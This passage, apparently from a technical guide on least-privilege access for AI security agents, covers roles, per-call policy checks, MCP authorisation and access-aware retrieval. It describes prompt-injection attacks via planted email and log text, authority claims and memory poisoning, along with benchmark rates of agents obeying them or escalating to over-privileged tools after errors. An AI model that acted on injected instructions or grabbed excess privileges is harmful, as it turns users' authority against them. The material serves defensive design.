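Errors caused much of the use of powerful tools. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to a powerful tool in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. In the phishing case, an agent whose isolation request times out might open a remote command session and shut down the laptop's network connection by hand. That would work, but the same permission would also let the agent delete files. The agent cannot do this if its role doesn't allow remote sessions.

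General safety training did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues applied an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the same model's use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Such training does not teach a model to avoid using an administrator's tool for a legitimate request.

Telling the model to use the least powerful tool worked better, though Yang and colleagues found that the effect weakened as errors accumulated. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the tasks on eight models and also tried labelling each tool with its power on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B:

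| Help given to the model | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Completed with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The original measure overstates how well the remedies work because it doesn't count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though a retry would have worked. Labels mostly delayed the switch to a powerful tool in this way. Even with both kinds of help, the model used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one, but without help it completed only 19.9% of tasks because it usually stopped after three errors and reported them. Stopping to ask is often the right response for an agent that can disconnect people's laptops.

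Further training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of cautious tool use, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised them for switching to more powerful ones too early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0% of tasks, with little loss on general tests. That is still high, and most security teams rent a model that they cannot retrain, but they can keep powerful tools out of its role.

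### Fewer tools for each step

Even a well-chosen role contains more than any one step requires. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend two levels of control. The role sets an upper bound on what the agent may ever do, and each task or step receives a subset:

tools for the step ⊆ tools for the task ⊆ tools in the role

The subset of tools a task needs is the task scope in the formula for effective permissions, and each step needs a smaller subset. For example, the phishing agent needs only the mail tool while it reads the reported email, and only the sign-in logs while it checks for a stolen password.

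In CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, developers can attach one list of tools to an agent and another to a task. The task's list overrides the agent's. Del Rosario and colleagues point out that if the developer doesn't define a list for the task, the task inherits all of the agent's tools. A task's list can also include tools that aren't on the agent's list, so separate software should check that every tool on it belongs to the role.

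One way to choose the subset is to have a model write the whole plan, with a tool for each step, before it reads any outside material. An attacker's email then cannot add a step. But an investigator seldom knows the third step before seeing the result of the second, and if the model revises its plan after reading the email, the attacker can influence the plan again.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, choose the tools afresh at each step with a method called risk-aware causal gating. Developers describe what each tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. Software then finds a route to the goal, with a penalty for risky tools, and shows the model only the tools useful for the next step. A riskier tool must pass another test:

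visible tools = { t ∈ F : risk(t) is low, or A(t) ⊆ s }

F contains the tools useful for the next step, s contains the facts established so far, and A(t) contains the facts that must be established before the model may see tool t. For device isolation, A(t) could contain "suspicious sign-in confirmed". This requirement supplies the rule about the order of actions that Sandhu and colleagues left outside RBAC. The model can't choose the tool until those facts are established, whereas a run-time block stops the call after the model has chosen it.

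Iyer and Babu tested the method with a simulated agent that obeyed every malicious instruction if it could see the necessary tool. With all tools visible, all 240 attacks succeeded. When the software showed only the tools needed for the next step but ignored risk, 25% succeeded. With the full method, no attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed every task. Seven real models showed the same drop from 25% to zero.

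Those figures depend heavily on the benchmark, which the researchers built themselves. The 25% matches the share of attack tasks in which they had placed a dangerous shortcut. The method's performance also depends on its settings. When the penalty for risk was too small, it failed half the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool.

Its main weakness is the list of established facts. When Iyer and Babu let attackers forge an entry, the attack success rate went back up to 25%. They require these facts to come from trusted sources, such as a user's confirmation, and never from the text of an email. That is harder in security operations, where attackers create much of the evidence. For example, someone who has stolen a security analyst's password could sign in from abroad to make the agent isolate the analyst's laptop.

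### How roles widen

A role that fits an agent at first may stop fitting as the agent's work changes. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its work appears to be read-only. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. The team doesn't redesign the role and ends up granting broader access than it intended. Microsoft calls this kind of growth in access "quiet, incremental, and rarely revisited".

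The same thing could happen in the phishing example. Suppose the agent had started with only read permissions and proved good at spotting stolen accounts. The team decides to let it isolate laptops, and the quickest way is to assign it the existing Responder role. That role also includes permission to disable accounts, which the team had not discussed.

Microsoft recommends reviewing access regularly, removing stale permissions and requiring new approval whenever an agent's work changes materially. Reviewers should also check for harmful combinations of roles. A review of the logs would show that the agent had never disabled an account, and the administrator could remove that permission.

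Accounts usually have many permissions they don't use. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. They propose an automatic audit that suggests removing permissions an agent has not used and adding those it repeatedly requests. The owner decides on each change, because frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission but not that it can safely hold it all the time. They also warn that additions that each look reasonable can together give a role too many permissions.

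A fixed limit guards against that. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), an agent's active permissions can grow and shrink as it works, but only within a limit that the user sets at the start. Only a new grant from the user can raise that limit, however good the agent's track record is.

However, usage logs can't identify tools that an agent uses but doesn't need. The operations assistant called its command terminal in 31% of runs, so a reviewer looking for unused permissions would have kept it. Only removing the terminal showed that the assistant could do without it. A thorough review therefore repeats this test for the most dangerous tools, even those an agent uses every day.

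### Tools for rare emergencies

Both methods can remove a tool that the agent will badly need one day. Suppose one task in 500 is an emergency that the agent can handle only by disabling an account. Averaged over all tasks, the necessity of that permission is at most 1/500, or 0.002. PRISM would see no reason to keep it, because Luo and colleagues tested settings that tolerate a predicted failure rate of 22–38%. The test might not even include an emergency. A random sample of 325 tasks, the number in their benchmarks, would have about a 52% chance of containing none:

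(1 − 1/500)³²⁵ ≈ 0.52

This is a serious objection to averaging over ordinary work, but less so to removal tests. PRISM measures how necessary a permission is for a particular task, so the permission would score close to 1 on the emergency. The team can write emergency scenarios, such as an attacker using a stolen account at 3 a.m., and test them separately. To keep the everyday role small, it can then put the extra tools in an emergency role, which the agent receives only for a limited time and under stated conditions.

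The team also has to test how often its restrictions interfere with legitimate work, since a role with no tools would score best if judged only on the attacks it prevents. Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should judge least-privilege methods on wrongly refused requests and the burden on users, as well as on the attacks they prevent.

Scenarios written in advance can't cover an emergency that nobody has imagined. PRISM's router may detect that an unfamiliar task fits no role well and prompt a user to confirm extra tools, but at night there may be no one to respond. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a stable mix of tasks, and that these requests would become the main manual burden if the mix changed. It is safer to leave a permission as powerful as disabling an administrator's account with a person, and to make sure that someone like Ben is on call.

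## Checking each tool call

A well-chosen role lets the agent isolate laptops, but software still has to check at each call whether the agent may isolate that particular laptop, at that time, for the person who asked. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking every call against a written policy before it runs, and passing along the identities of both the agent and the user.

Suppose Ben finds suspicious software on LT-2231, the laptop of the employee who typed a password into the fake sign-in page. He asks the agent to isolate it, and the call goes through these steps:

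1. **Proposal.** The model produces a call to `isolate_device` with the argument LT-2231.
2. **Identity.** The enforcement point verifies the token that came with the call. It names `triage-agent` and Ben.
3. **Role lookup.** Device isolation is among the permissions that Ben and the agent share.
4. **Argument check.** The company's inventory lists LT-2231 as an ordinary employee laptop, and the incident record links it to Ben's case. The agent has isolated nothing else in the past hour.
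5. **Decision.** One rule allows the call and no rule forbids it.
6. **Execution.** The enforcement point forwards exactly the call it checked. The device management system makes its own check and cuts the laptop off.
7. **Record.** The enforcement point logs the people and programs involved, the arguments, the rule that matched and the result.

The policy behind steps 2 to 5 could look like this:

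```
identity = verify(call.token)
shared   = permissions(identity.user) ∩ permissions(identity.agent)
device   = inventory[call.device_id]

FORBID isolate_device IF device.group IN {servers, security_team}

ALLOW isolate_device IF
    isolate_device IN shared
    AND device.group = employee_laptops
    AND device IN run.incident.devices
    AND current_time < run.end_time
    AND isolations_in_past_hour < 3

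OTHERWISE DENY
```

The last line is the default deny. A call goes through only if some rule allows it, so a tool that nobody thought about stays blocked:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for LT-2231 | Allow | Every condition holds |
| Ana asks for LT-2231 | Deny | Ana's role lacks device isolation |
| Ben asks for the mail server | Deny | The forbid rule covers servers |
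| Ben asks for a laptop outside the incident | Deny | The incident record doesn't list it |
| Ben asks for a fourth laptop within an hour | Deny | The limit is three |
| The agent calls `wipe_device` | Deny | No rule mentions this tool |

The model supplies only the device's identifier. Software looks up the device's group and the incident, because a malicious email might cause the model to describe a server as a laptop. In a checklist for teams about to deploy an agent, Surapani and colleagues ask whether any authorisation depends on the model's stated intent being true. They think most deployments would do badly on that question.

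A denial also needs a planned response. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a policy system for agents, offers three: stop the run, ask the user, or return an error message to the model. The default is the third, with a message that tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments". That suits an office assistant, but it is risky in security operations because, as Yang and colleagues found, errors already push some agents towards more powerful tools. If an agent isn't allowed to isolate a laptop, the message should tell it to stop and ask Ben.

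### Which tools the model sees

Software can restrict an agent's tools by leaving some out of the list the agent requests, or by refusing a call the agent makes. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built a proxy for MCP that does both. An administrator labels each tool with a domain, such as payments or identity, and a policy file maps each role to the domains it may use. The proxy returns only the tools in the role's domains, then checks a tool's label again when the agent calls it.

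Hiding tools from the model makes it less likely to call them and keeps its input short. But a hidden tool still runs on its server, and the model may call it if an attacker's email mentions its name or if the model makes up a name that happens to match. Only the second check, made when a tool is called, blocks these attempts.

The list also comes too early to enforce most of the policy above. The agent receives it before anyone has chosen a laptop, so the software can't yet check the laptop against the inventory. If the software relied on the list alone, it would have to allow `isolate_device` for every device or for none.

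### Why the tool's name is not enough

Suppose the agent searches sign-in logs with a tool called `run_query`. The role table has the entry "Query sign-in logs: Yes", so an administrator allows `run_query`. If the tool accepts any query on the company's security database, the agent can also read mail records and personnel data. Allowing a tool called `run_command` is worse, because that one permission covers everything the computer can do.

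*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between an operator, such as "transfer money", and an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". An ordinary OAuth scope covers only the operator. In the paper's simulated attacks, every call that kept the permitted tool but changed the amount or the recipient passed the scope check.

Rules on arguments close much of this gap:

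```
ALLOW run_query IF
    dataset = "sign_in_logs"
    AND end_time - start_time <= 7 days
    AND count(accounts) <= 20
```

The agent can now look up the accounts that received the phishing email, but it cannot copy a year of sign-ins for the whole company in one call. It could still make fifty calls with twenty accounts each. Progent's rules can cap the length of a list, but they cover only the arguments of the current call. Capping the total requires a counter that persists across calls, as the hourly limit on isolations does.

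A tool call's arguments have to be structured for a rule to check them reliably. A rule can compare a device identifier with a list, but a shell command is free text. An attacker can write the same command in many ways, and pattern matching will miss some of them. It is safer to replace `run_command` with several narrow tools, each with its own arguments, and to let only people use the general tool.

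There is some evidence that auditing each call stops more attacks than checking tool names alone. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested both approaches on 76 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in banking, travel, messaging and office data. The attack success rate was 9.6% with only a list of permitted tool names and 2.0% with a fuller audit of each call. The test replayed recorded runs, so it could not show whether an agent would get around a block or finish its task another way after being blocked. An older method, in which a model picks the tools before the run starts, let through 6.5% of attacks in live runs, so a well-chosen list of names already gives substantial protection.

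### Where to put the check

A team can state limits on tool calls in the prompt, or enforce them in the agent framework, in a proxy in front of the MCP servers, or in the target system.

| Place | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing for certain; it only instructs the model | Any call the model makes anyway |
| Agent framework | All calls made through the framework, including its built-in tools | Requests from other programs, or from a user who goes around the framework |
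| MCP proxy | Calls from any agent connected through it | Built-in tools and direct connections |
| Target system | Every request that reaches it, by any route | The purpose of the task, and the agent's actions elsewhere |

Instructions in the prompt are the easiest option to implement, and Uppala's experiment tested how far they can be trusted. It used 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and 200 tasks designed to draw an agent outside its role. There were 50 tasks of each of four kinds: open requests for a forbidden operation, requests that only implied one, requests that claimed special authority, and harmless requests followed by a forbidden one. One task, of a kind familiar to security teams, used a claimed security escalation and administrator's approval to ask a messaging agent to revoke access tokens in bulk.

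Three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the model saw the tools of both the permitted and the forbidden domain, between 71 and 182 of them, with no guidance. In the second, the prompt also listed the permitted tools by name and prohibited all others. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool:

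| Model | No guidance | Prompt with a list | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5. Without guidance, it chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks, including one in which a supposed finance chief told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Giving it the list of permitted tools cut that to 22%. Qwen did worst on implied requests, choosing a forbidden tool in 58% of those tasks even with the list.

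These rates probably overstate the danger for some models, because Uppala required the model to call a tool every time. In a separate test, models could decline to call a tool when given 100 requests that the permitted tools could not meet. Given only the prompt, Haiku made no call for 99% of these requests, Qwen for 35% and Llama for 13%. The models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may obey a list more reliably. But an administrator would have to measure that for each model and again after every upgrade.

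The proxy's 0% doesn't depend on the model. Let A be the tools the role permits and V the tools the model can see. The proxy ensures that

V ⊆ A

so whatever the model picks from V is permitted, and the second check rejects any name outside A. The result follows from the design, and running more tasks would not have changed it.

This result is weaker than it seems because "permitted" means only that the tool's label matches the role. If someone labels a refund tool "analytics", an analytics agent can issue refunds and the measured rate stays at 0%. The proxy also doesn't limit arguments by role, so an agent that may isolate one laptop may isolate all of them. Uppala excludes a stolen signing key, a tampered tool registry, and a second agent with broader permissions. A model without the right tool may also use a wrong one. On requests it could not meet, Llama still called some permitted tool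 71% of the time behind the proxy. A security agent that cannot disable an account might similarly isolate a laptop for no good reason.

The proxy did little harm to ordinary work overall. On 140 legitimate requests, Llama's success rate rose from 73.6% with no guidance to 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 59.3% to 48.6%. Haiku completed less than a fifth under every condition. The proxy never refused a permitted call, so Uppala attributes the differences to the changed list of tools. The proxy also added little delay. On a single test machine, it took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to produce a tool list, and 2.5 milliseconds or less in 95% of cases, while a model's reply takes at least half a second.

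A check in the agent framework can cover more tools than a check in a proxy. Shi and colleagues built Progent as both a library and a proxy. The library takes a few lines of code to add and also covers tools built into the agent, such as a file editor. The proxy works with a finished product whose code the customer cannot change, but it misses built-in tools that don't use MCP.

The framework has a different weakness, which is that it often runs on a computer the user controls. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of agents that write medical reports, points out that a signed-in user can get past client-side checks with an intercepting proxy, a program that alters outgoing requests. If the only check runs on Ana's computer, she could change the device identifier after the check.

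A proxy in front of the servers helps only if the agent has no other way to reach them. An agent that finds a password for the device management system in a configuration file could bypass the proxy. The team can keep such credentials on the proxy and run the agent in a sandbox that can connect only to the proxy. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that a sandbox can block legitimate work and does not by itself prevent prompt injection.

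The target system should therefore check again. It receives every request, including those from a forgotten script or a thief with a stolen token. It also has the latest data, whereas the proxy's copy of the inventory may be out of date if an administrator has just reclassified LT-2231 as a server. The second check also guards against mistakes in the first policy, unless the team copied the same rules into both places.

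This second check is useful only if the request still identifies both Ben and the agent. If a proxy signs in with one powerful account of its own, it becomes a confused deputy, which means a user or agent can get it to perform actions that they aren't authorized to perform themselves.

The target's checks cannot replace the earlier ones, however. The target has no record that Ben asked about one laptop, or that the agent has just read an attacker's email, so it can't distinguish a permitted call that Ben wanted from one that injected text caused.

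### Policies written for the task

Several research systems replace a fixed policy with a narrower one for each task or step. Progent has a model write rules on tools and arguments. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) limits the tools at each step and uses a second model to judge risky calls. PAuth, by Sharma and colleagues, works out the exact calls that the user's request implies. Parkinson and colleagues also mention Conseca, which generates policies for each task, and MiniScope, which derives a hierarchy of permissions.

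| System | Attacks or off-task calls that got through | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | About the same as without it |
| AgenTRIM | 2.3%, down from 24.3% | 77.1% of tasks completed, up from 71.1% |
| PAuth | None of 634 without asking the user | 71 of 100 tasks ran without asking the user |

All three teams used AgentDojo or a benchmark built on it, but their set-ups differed, as the two starting rates show. Their results in the table therefore can't be ranked against each other. None of the tests involved security operations.

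**Progent** starts with a policy that a model derives from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside material. If Ben asks about the stolen account and LT-2231, the first policy might allow sign-in queries for that account and the isolation of that laptop. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the set of calls A(P) that the old policy allows with the set A(P′) under the new one. The change takes effect automatically only if

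A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change that adds a permission needs approval, so a manipulated model can propose a wider policy but can't put it into effect on its own. In AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

The 1.0% comes from a test in which the software approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. The first policy, with no later changes, let 2.5% of attacks through. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

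Incident response would probably need approval more often, because an investigator who finds a second infected laptop has to expand the policy to include it. Hidden text can also prompt a request to expand the policy, such as by adding the security team's laptops. Ben sees a request for one more device in both cases and has to tell them apart.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them. One mistake is easy to make because Progent applies the company's general rules first and uses a task's own policy only when no general rule covers the call. If the general rules allow `isolate_device` without restriction, the agent can isolate any device during any task, however narrow the task's policy is. The intersection rule would instead require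 every limit to allow the call. A company that uses Progent should therefore write its general rules mainly as prohibitions.

Researchers also disagree about how much Progent reduces useful work. Shi and colleagues report almost no loss, while Betser and colleagues show a clear one. The question is still open because Betser and colleagues took their figures from a third team's paper and could not rerun Progent.

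By default, **AgenTRIM** treats tools that only read as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. When the agent proposes a reading step, it gets all the low-risk tools. When it proposes a change, it gets only the tools it named, and a second model approves or rejects each call. The second model receives a short summary of the task's progress but none of the agent's reasoning. The summary draws on the results of earlier calls, so an attacker's text might still influence it.

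In three of AgentDojo's four settings, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded against AgenTRIM. In the fourth, a workplace chat, 12.7% did. Most of those came from a single planted instruction to visit a website, which worked about half the time because visiting a page counts as reading. Reading can itself do harm when an agent investigates phishing reports, since reported mail contains confidential data and opening a link can alert the attacker. A team could label such tools high-risk, but when Betser and colleagues labelled every tool that way, the agents completed far fewer tasks. AgenTRIM also takes about 1.85 times as long as an unprotected agent and costs twice as much to run.

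**PAuth** moves the check to the server that owns the tool. Suppose Ben writes, "Isolate the laptop named in alert 52." He signs the text so that the agent can't alter it, and each server involved receives a copy. A model on the device management server translates the text into a short program, and ordinary software reduces that to the one call the server should expect:

`isolate_device(get_alert(52).device_id)`

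When the agent fetches the alert, the alert system returns the identifier LT-2231 with its signature and a record of where the identifier came from. The agent includes these with its call. The device management server verifies the signature and compares the call with the one it expected. If hidden text has led the agent to name another laptop, the two calls don't match, and the server refers the call to Ben.

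The servers' models never receive the email, so an attacker's text cannot reach them. Translation cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task. After Sharma and colleagues rewrote the 29 tasks that had needed a prompt, filling in details such as names and times, all 100 tasks ran without one.

PAuth suits precise instructions better than investigations. "Find out which laptop the attacker used and isolate it" leaves the choice of laptop to the agent's judgement. PAuth represents that choice with a placeholder that matches no value, so Ben would have to approve the call. During an overnight run, nobody is there to write or sign the task, so a team would need to sign standing instructions in advance.

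This check also doesn't replace roles. Ana could sign the same sentence, and the call would still match it. Sharma and colleagues distinguish access control, which sets the limits for every task, from PAuth, which establishes whether a call is part of the current task. A role that allows the agent to isolate any employee's laptop doesn't mean Ben asked it to isolate the one next to LT-2231.

### What MCP provides

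Few of these research features exist in the Model Context Protocol, the standard that most agents use. *Authorization* (2026), the July version of its rules, makes authorisation optional and applies to servers that an agent reaches over the web. A server that runs as a program on the same computer as the agent takes its credentials from its environment, so one on Ben's laptop may hold whatever passwords Ben has stored there.

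Where the rules apply, every web request must carry an access token. The server must verify that the token was issued for it, refuse any other, and never pass the token on to another service. If the token is valid but too narrow, the server should name the missing scope:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="laptops:isolate"
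```

A server may choose the required scope based on the call's arguments. For example, it could require `laptops:isolate` for LT-2231 and `servers:isolate` for the mail server. This gives a team a standard way to enforce part of an argument rule.

The client can then request a new token. Under the specification, the request should include the missing scope and all the scopes the client requested before, so that it keeps the access it still needs. As a result, the agent's access tends to grow during a run. An agent that needed permission to isolate a device once, at ten o'clock, may still have it at eleven when it opens an attacker's email. The company can prevent this at its authorisation server by refusing the wider request or issuing tokens that expire quickly.

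MCP doesn't define what `laptops:isolate` means or how many laptops it covers, and it leaves the design of the authorisation server open. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that a deployment can span several systems and organisations, which must all trust one another in the right way. If the device management vendor thinks `laptops:isolate` covers one laptop and Ben's company thinks it covers a department, both can follow the specification and still get the wrong result.

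### Agents that use a screen

Some agents operate a browser or a desktop as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking. Security teams may want one for an old console that has no other interface. The agent's call then looks like this:

`click(x=812, y=440)`

A click's arguments are screen coordinates, which don't show what operation the click will perform. The same click might isolate LT-2231, isolate the mail server or close a window, depending on what is on the screen. A policy based on tool names can only allow or forbid all clicking, and a policy based on device groups can't be checked because coordinates don't identify a device.

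Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot handle agents that work by clicking on a screen. They suggest a future version might confine clicks to one region of the screen. That could keep the agent inside one application, but a security console puts harmless and drastic buttons side by side, and the buttons move when someone resizes the window. Another model could judge each click from the screen, but it would be reading the same page as the agent, including any text an attacker had placed there.

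The console's server can still check the action, because it receives a request to isolate a particular device and looks up the account that sent it. This check is weak if the agent uses Ben's open browser session, since the server then applies all of Ben's permissions. If the agent has its own account with a narrow role, the server will reject a request to disable an account, whatever the agent clicks.

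## Controlling what agents read and where it can flow

A security agent has to read text that attackers write, such as the body of a phishing email, the name of its attachment, the username in a failed sign-in and the strings inside a piece of malware. It is therefore likely to encounter planted instructions in its ordinary work, whereas an office assistant may encounter them only occasionally.

Attackers can put text in logs without anyone opening an attachment. A web server records the address each visitor requests and the browser name the visitor supplies, and the visitor can put anything in either. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that a single request can therefore contain both an attack and a message telling the AI analyst to ignore it.

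### Why roles don't stop an injected call

Suppose Ben asks the agent to investigate the phishing alert and contain whatever is infected. The incident record lists two ordinary laptops, LT-2231 and one belonging to the colleague who reported the email. The email contains a hidden claim that the colleague's laptop is infected. The model treats this claim as true and proposes to isolate that laptop.

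| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Identity | The call comes from `triage-agent`, acting for Ben |
| Role | Ben and the agent may both isolate devices |
| Arguments | The device is an ordinary laptop in this incident |
| Hourly limit | The agent has isolated nothing else |
| Author of the text that prompted the call | Not checked |

The call succeeds, and the one employee who noticed the attack loses network access. The agent has become a confused deputy, using Ben's authority to act on behalf of the person who wrote the email.

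Surapani and colleagues argue that an authorisation decision needs a record of who passed authority to whom and a record of where the content behind the request came from. Roles supply only the first. *enclawed* (2026) makes a similar objection, that role-based control has "no notion of data sensitivity", so its framework for securing AI assistants does not use roles as the main control.

### How often injection succeeds

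Pandey and Bhujang planted instructions in synthetic security logs and gave the logs to GPT-4o-mini, with 120 malicious entries per test. The table shows how often the planted instructions worked, first with no defence and then with the defence that worked best on average. That defence marked log fields as untrusted and restricted the model to fixed answers.

| Planted text | Classifying, no defence | Classifying, defended | Summarising, no defence | Summarising, defended |
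|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 33% | 49% | 24% |
| Imitation of the log's own formatting | 17% | 16% | 96% | 38% |
| Text disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the misleading summaries omitted the attack or understated its seriousness, and few explicitly described it as harmless. A monitor that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

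GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and it had no tools in this test. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that could run commands. They investigated faults using cloud logs and similar records, 32 of which contained a planted command. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When Shah told the agents to report their findings and fix nothing, Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials, and every other model did so in less than 2%.

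Recognising an attack did not always stop an agent from running dangerous commands. Sonnet 4.6 noticed the planted text in 71.9% of trials, yet in 19.4% it ran some other command that Shah classed as dangerous. The three filters for incoming text that Shah could test caught at most one of the 32 records, although they detected the same text outside a log. Shah tested debugging agents with unusually broad tools, so a security agent with a narrow role should do less damage.

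Newer models resist older attacks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), existing attacks all failed against a recent model, but newly written ones succeeded 17.5% of the time. Small models remain vulnerable even to the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark. *CapLite* (2026) reports that 1,258 of 7,432 of these attacks (16.9%) succeeded against eight small models without a defence.

Tests that use fixed attacks also overstate how well defences work, because a real attacker can try again. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrote attacks according to whether earlier versions had worked. A filter called PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% of the adapted ones got through. Of five defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, only Progent, which restricts tool calls, remained effective against the adapted ones. Attacks also worked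 much more often when the user let what the agent found determine which action it took. Ben's request to contain "whatever is infected" does this.

### Filtering documents before the model reads them

An agent can also read too much without an attacker. Suppose Ana asks whether the company has seen a similar email before, and the agent searches old case files. One file is about an investigation of her manager, and only Ben may read it. If the search checks only the agent's permissions, Ana can learn about the investigation from the answer.

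Agents usually search documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits each document into passages and stores a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents each passage's meaning. It then gives the model the passages whose vectors are closest to the question. Access-aware retrieval adds a permission check before the model receives anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to do this:

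- **Metadata filtering** stores the access rules with each passage and applies them during the search. A change of policy may require updates to a great many passages.
- **Separate stores** keep restricted material apart. They suit the most sensitive documents but require duplicate copies.
- **Filtering after the search** drops forbidden passages from the results before the model sees them. If that one filter fails, nothing else protects the passage, so the book considers it insufficient alone.

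Filtering the model's answer is too late to reliably protect restricted information. A filter that removes a manager's name would miss a description such as "a senior person in finance", and the agent may have already put the information in a tool call or saved it to memory before the filter runs. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that ordinary permission rules do little to constrain what a model writes once it has the text.

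Exact checks have also done better than a language model's judgment. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, reports that permission checks inside the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero in 1,000 queries. ARBITER, which uses a language model to filter by role, scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both leaks and wrong refusals, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. *ARBITER* (2025) reports that the system is not yet good enough to deploy.

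Access checks take storage and time. A separate index for each role returns only permitted passages, but if ten roles share a passage, the company stores that passage's vector ten times. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) finds that one shared index with a filter is more efficient when a role is allowed to read most of the collection. Searches that follow links need a check at every step, as *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes. Otherwise, the agent could start from an alert Ana is allowed to read and follow links to her manager's file, which she is not.

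### Leaks through summaries, memory and shared indexes

Suppose Ben asks for a summary of all recent phishing cases, and the agent saves it in a folder the whole team can open. Ana can now read about her manager without opening the restricted file. To prevent this, the summary needs the permissions of everything that went into it:

readers(summary) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

If an agent summarizes one source that Ana and Ben may read and another that only Ben may read, only Ben may read the summary. The search index holds copies of documents, so a company that restricts a document but not the index can still leak it. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, lists badly configured access to vector databases as an overlooked danger.

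An agent's memory carries information from one person's session into another's. If Ben's feedback to one of Microsoft's agents mentions the manager's case, the agent might use that information in a later answer to Ana. The safest design stores a list of permitted readers with each memory entry and checks the list every time the entry is used.

Attackers can also use an agent's memory. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves the details of a malicious invoice on Monday. The invoice does no harm until Tuesday, when the user asks the agent to pay it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) covers eleven real attacks on agents, including one on ChatGPT's long-term memory.

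A managed security provider faces a greater risk because it defends many companies at once. If its agent searches a single index of all customers' incidents, an analyst working for one customer may learn that a competitor has suffered a breach. The provider can keep a separate index and memory for each customer and share only selected facts, such as the address of a fake sign-in page. This separation removes some useful context, since an attack on one customer often helps explain a later attack on another.

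### Labels that travel with the data

Access control decides whether an agent may open a file, while information-flow control also governs where the contents may go afterwards. Each item carries a label that sets its restrictions, and anything derived from the item inherits the label. The idea comes from 1970s work on classified material, and *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) credits it to the Bell–LaPadula model and Denning's lattice of information flow.

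Suppose Ana and Ben work for a defence supplier with three levels: Unclassified < Confidential < Secret. An agent's session takes the highest label of anything it has read, and output may go only to a destination cleared for that label:

session label = max(labels of all items read)

allow output to d if session label ≤ clearance(d)

The agent can write to a software vendor's support desk (cleared for Unclassified), the team's case file (Confidential), and a case system (Secret).

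| The agent reads | Item's label | Session label | Where it may write |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software fault report | Unclassified | Unclassified | All three |
| The reported email | Confidential | Confidential | Case file and Secret system |
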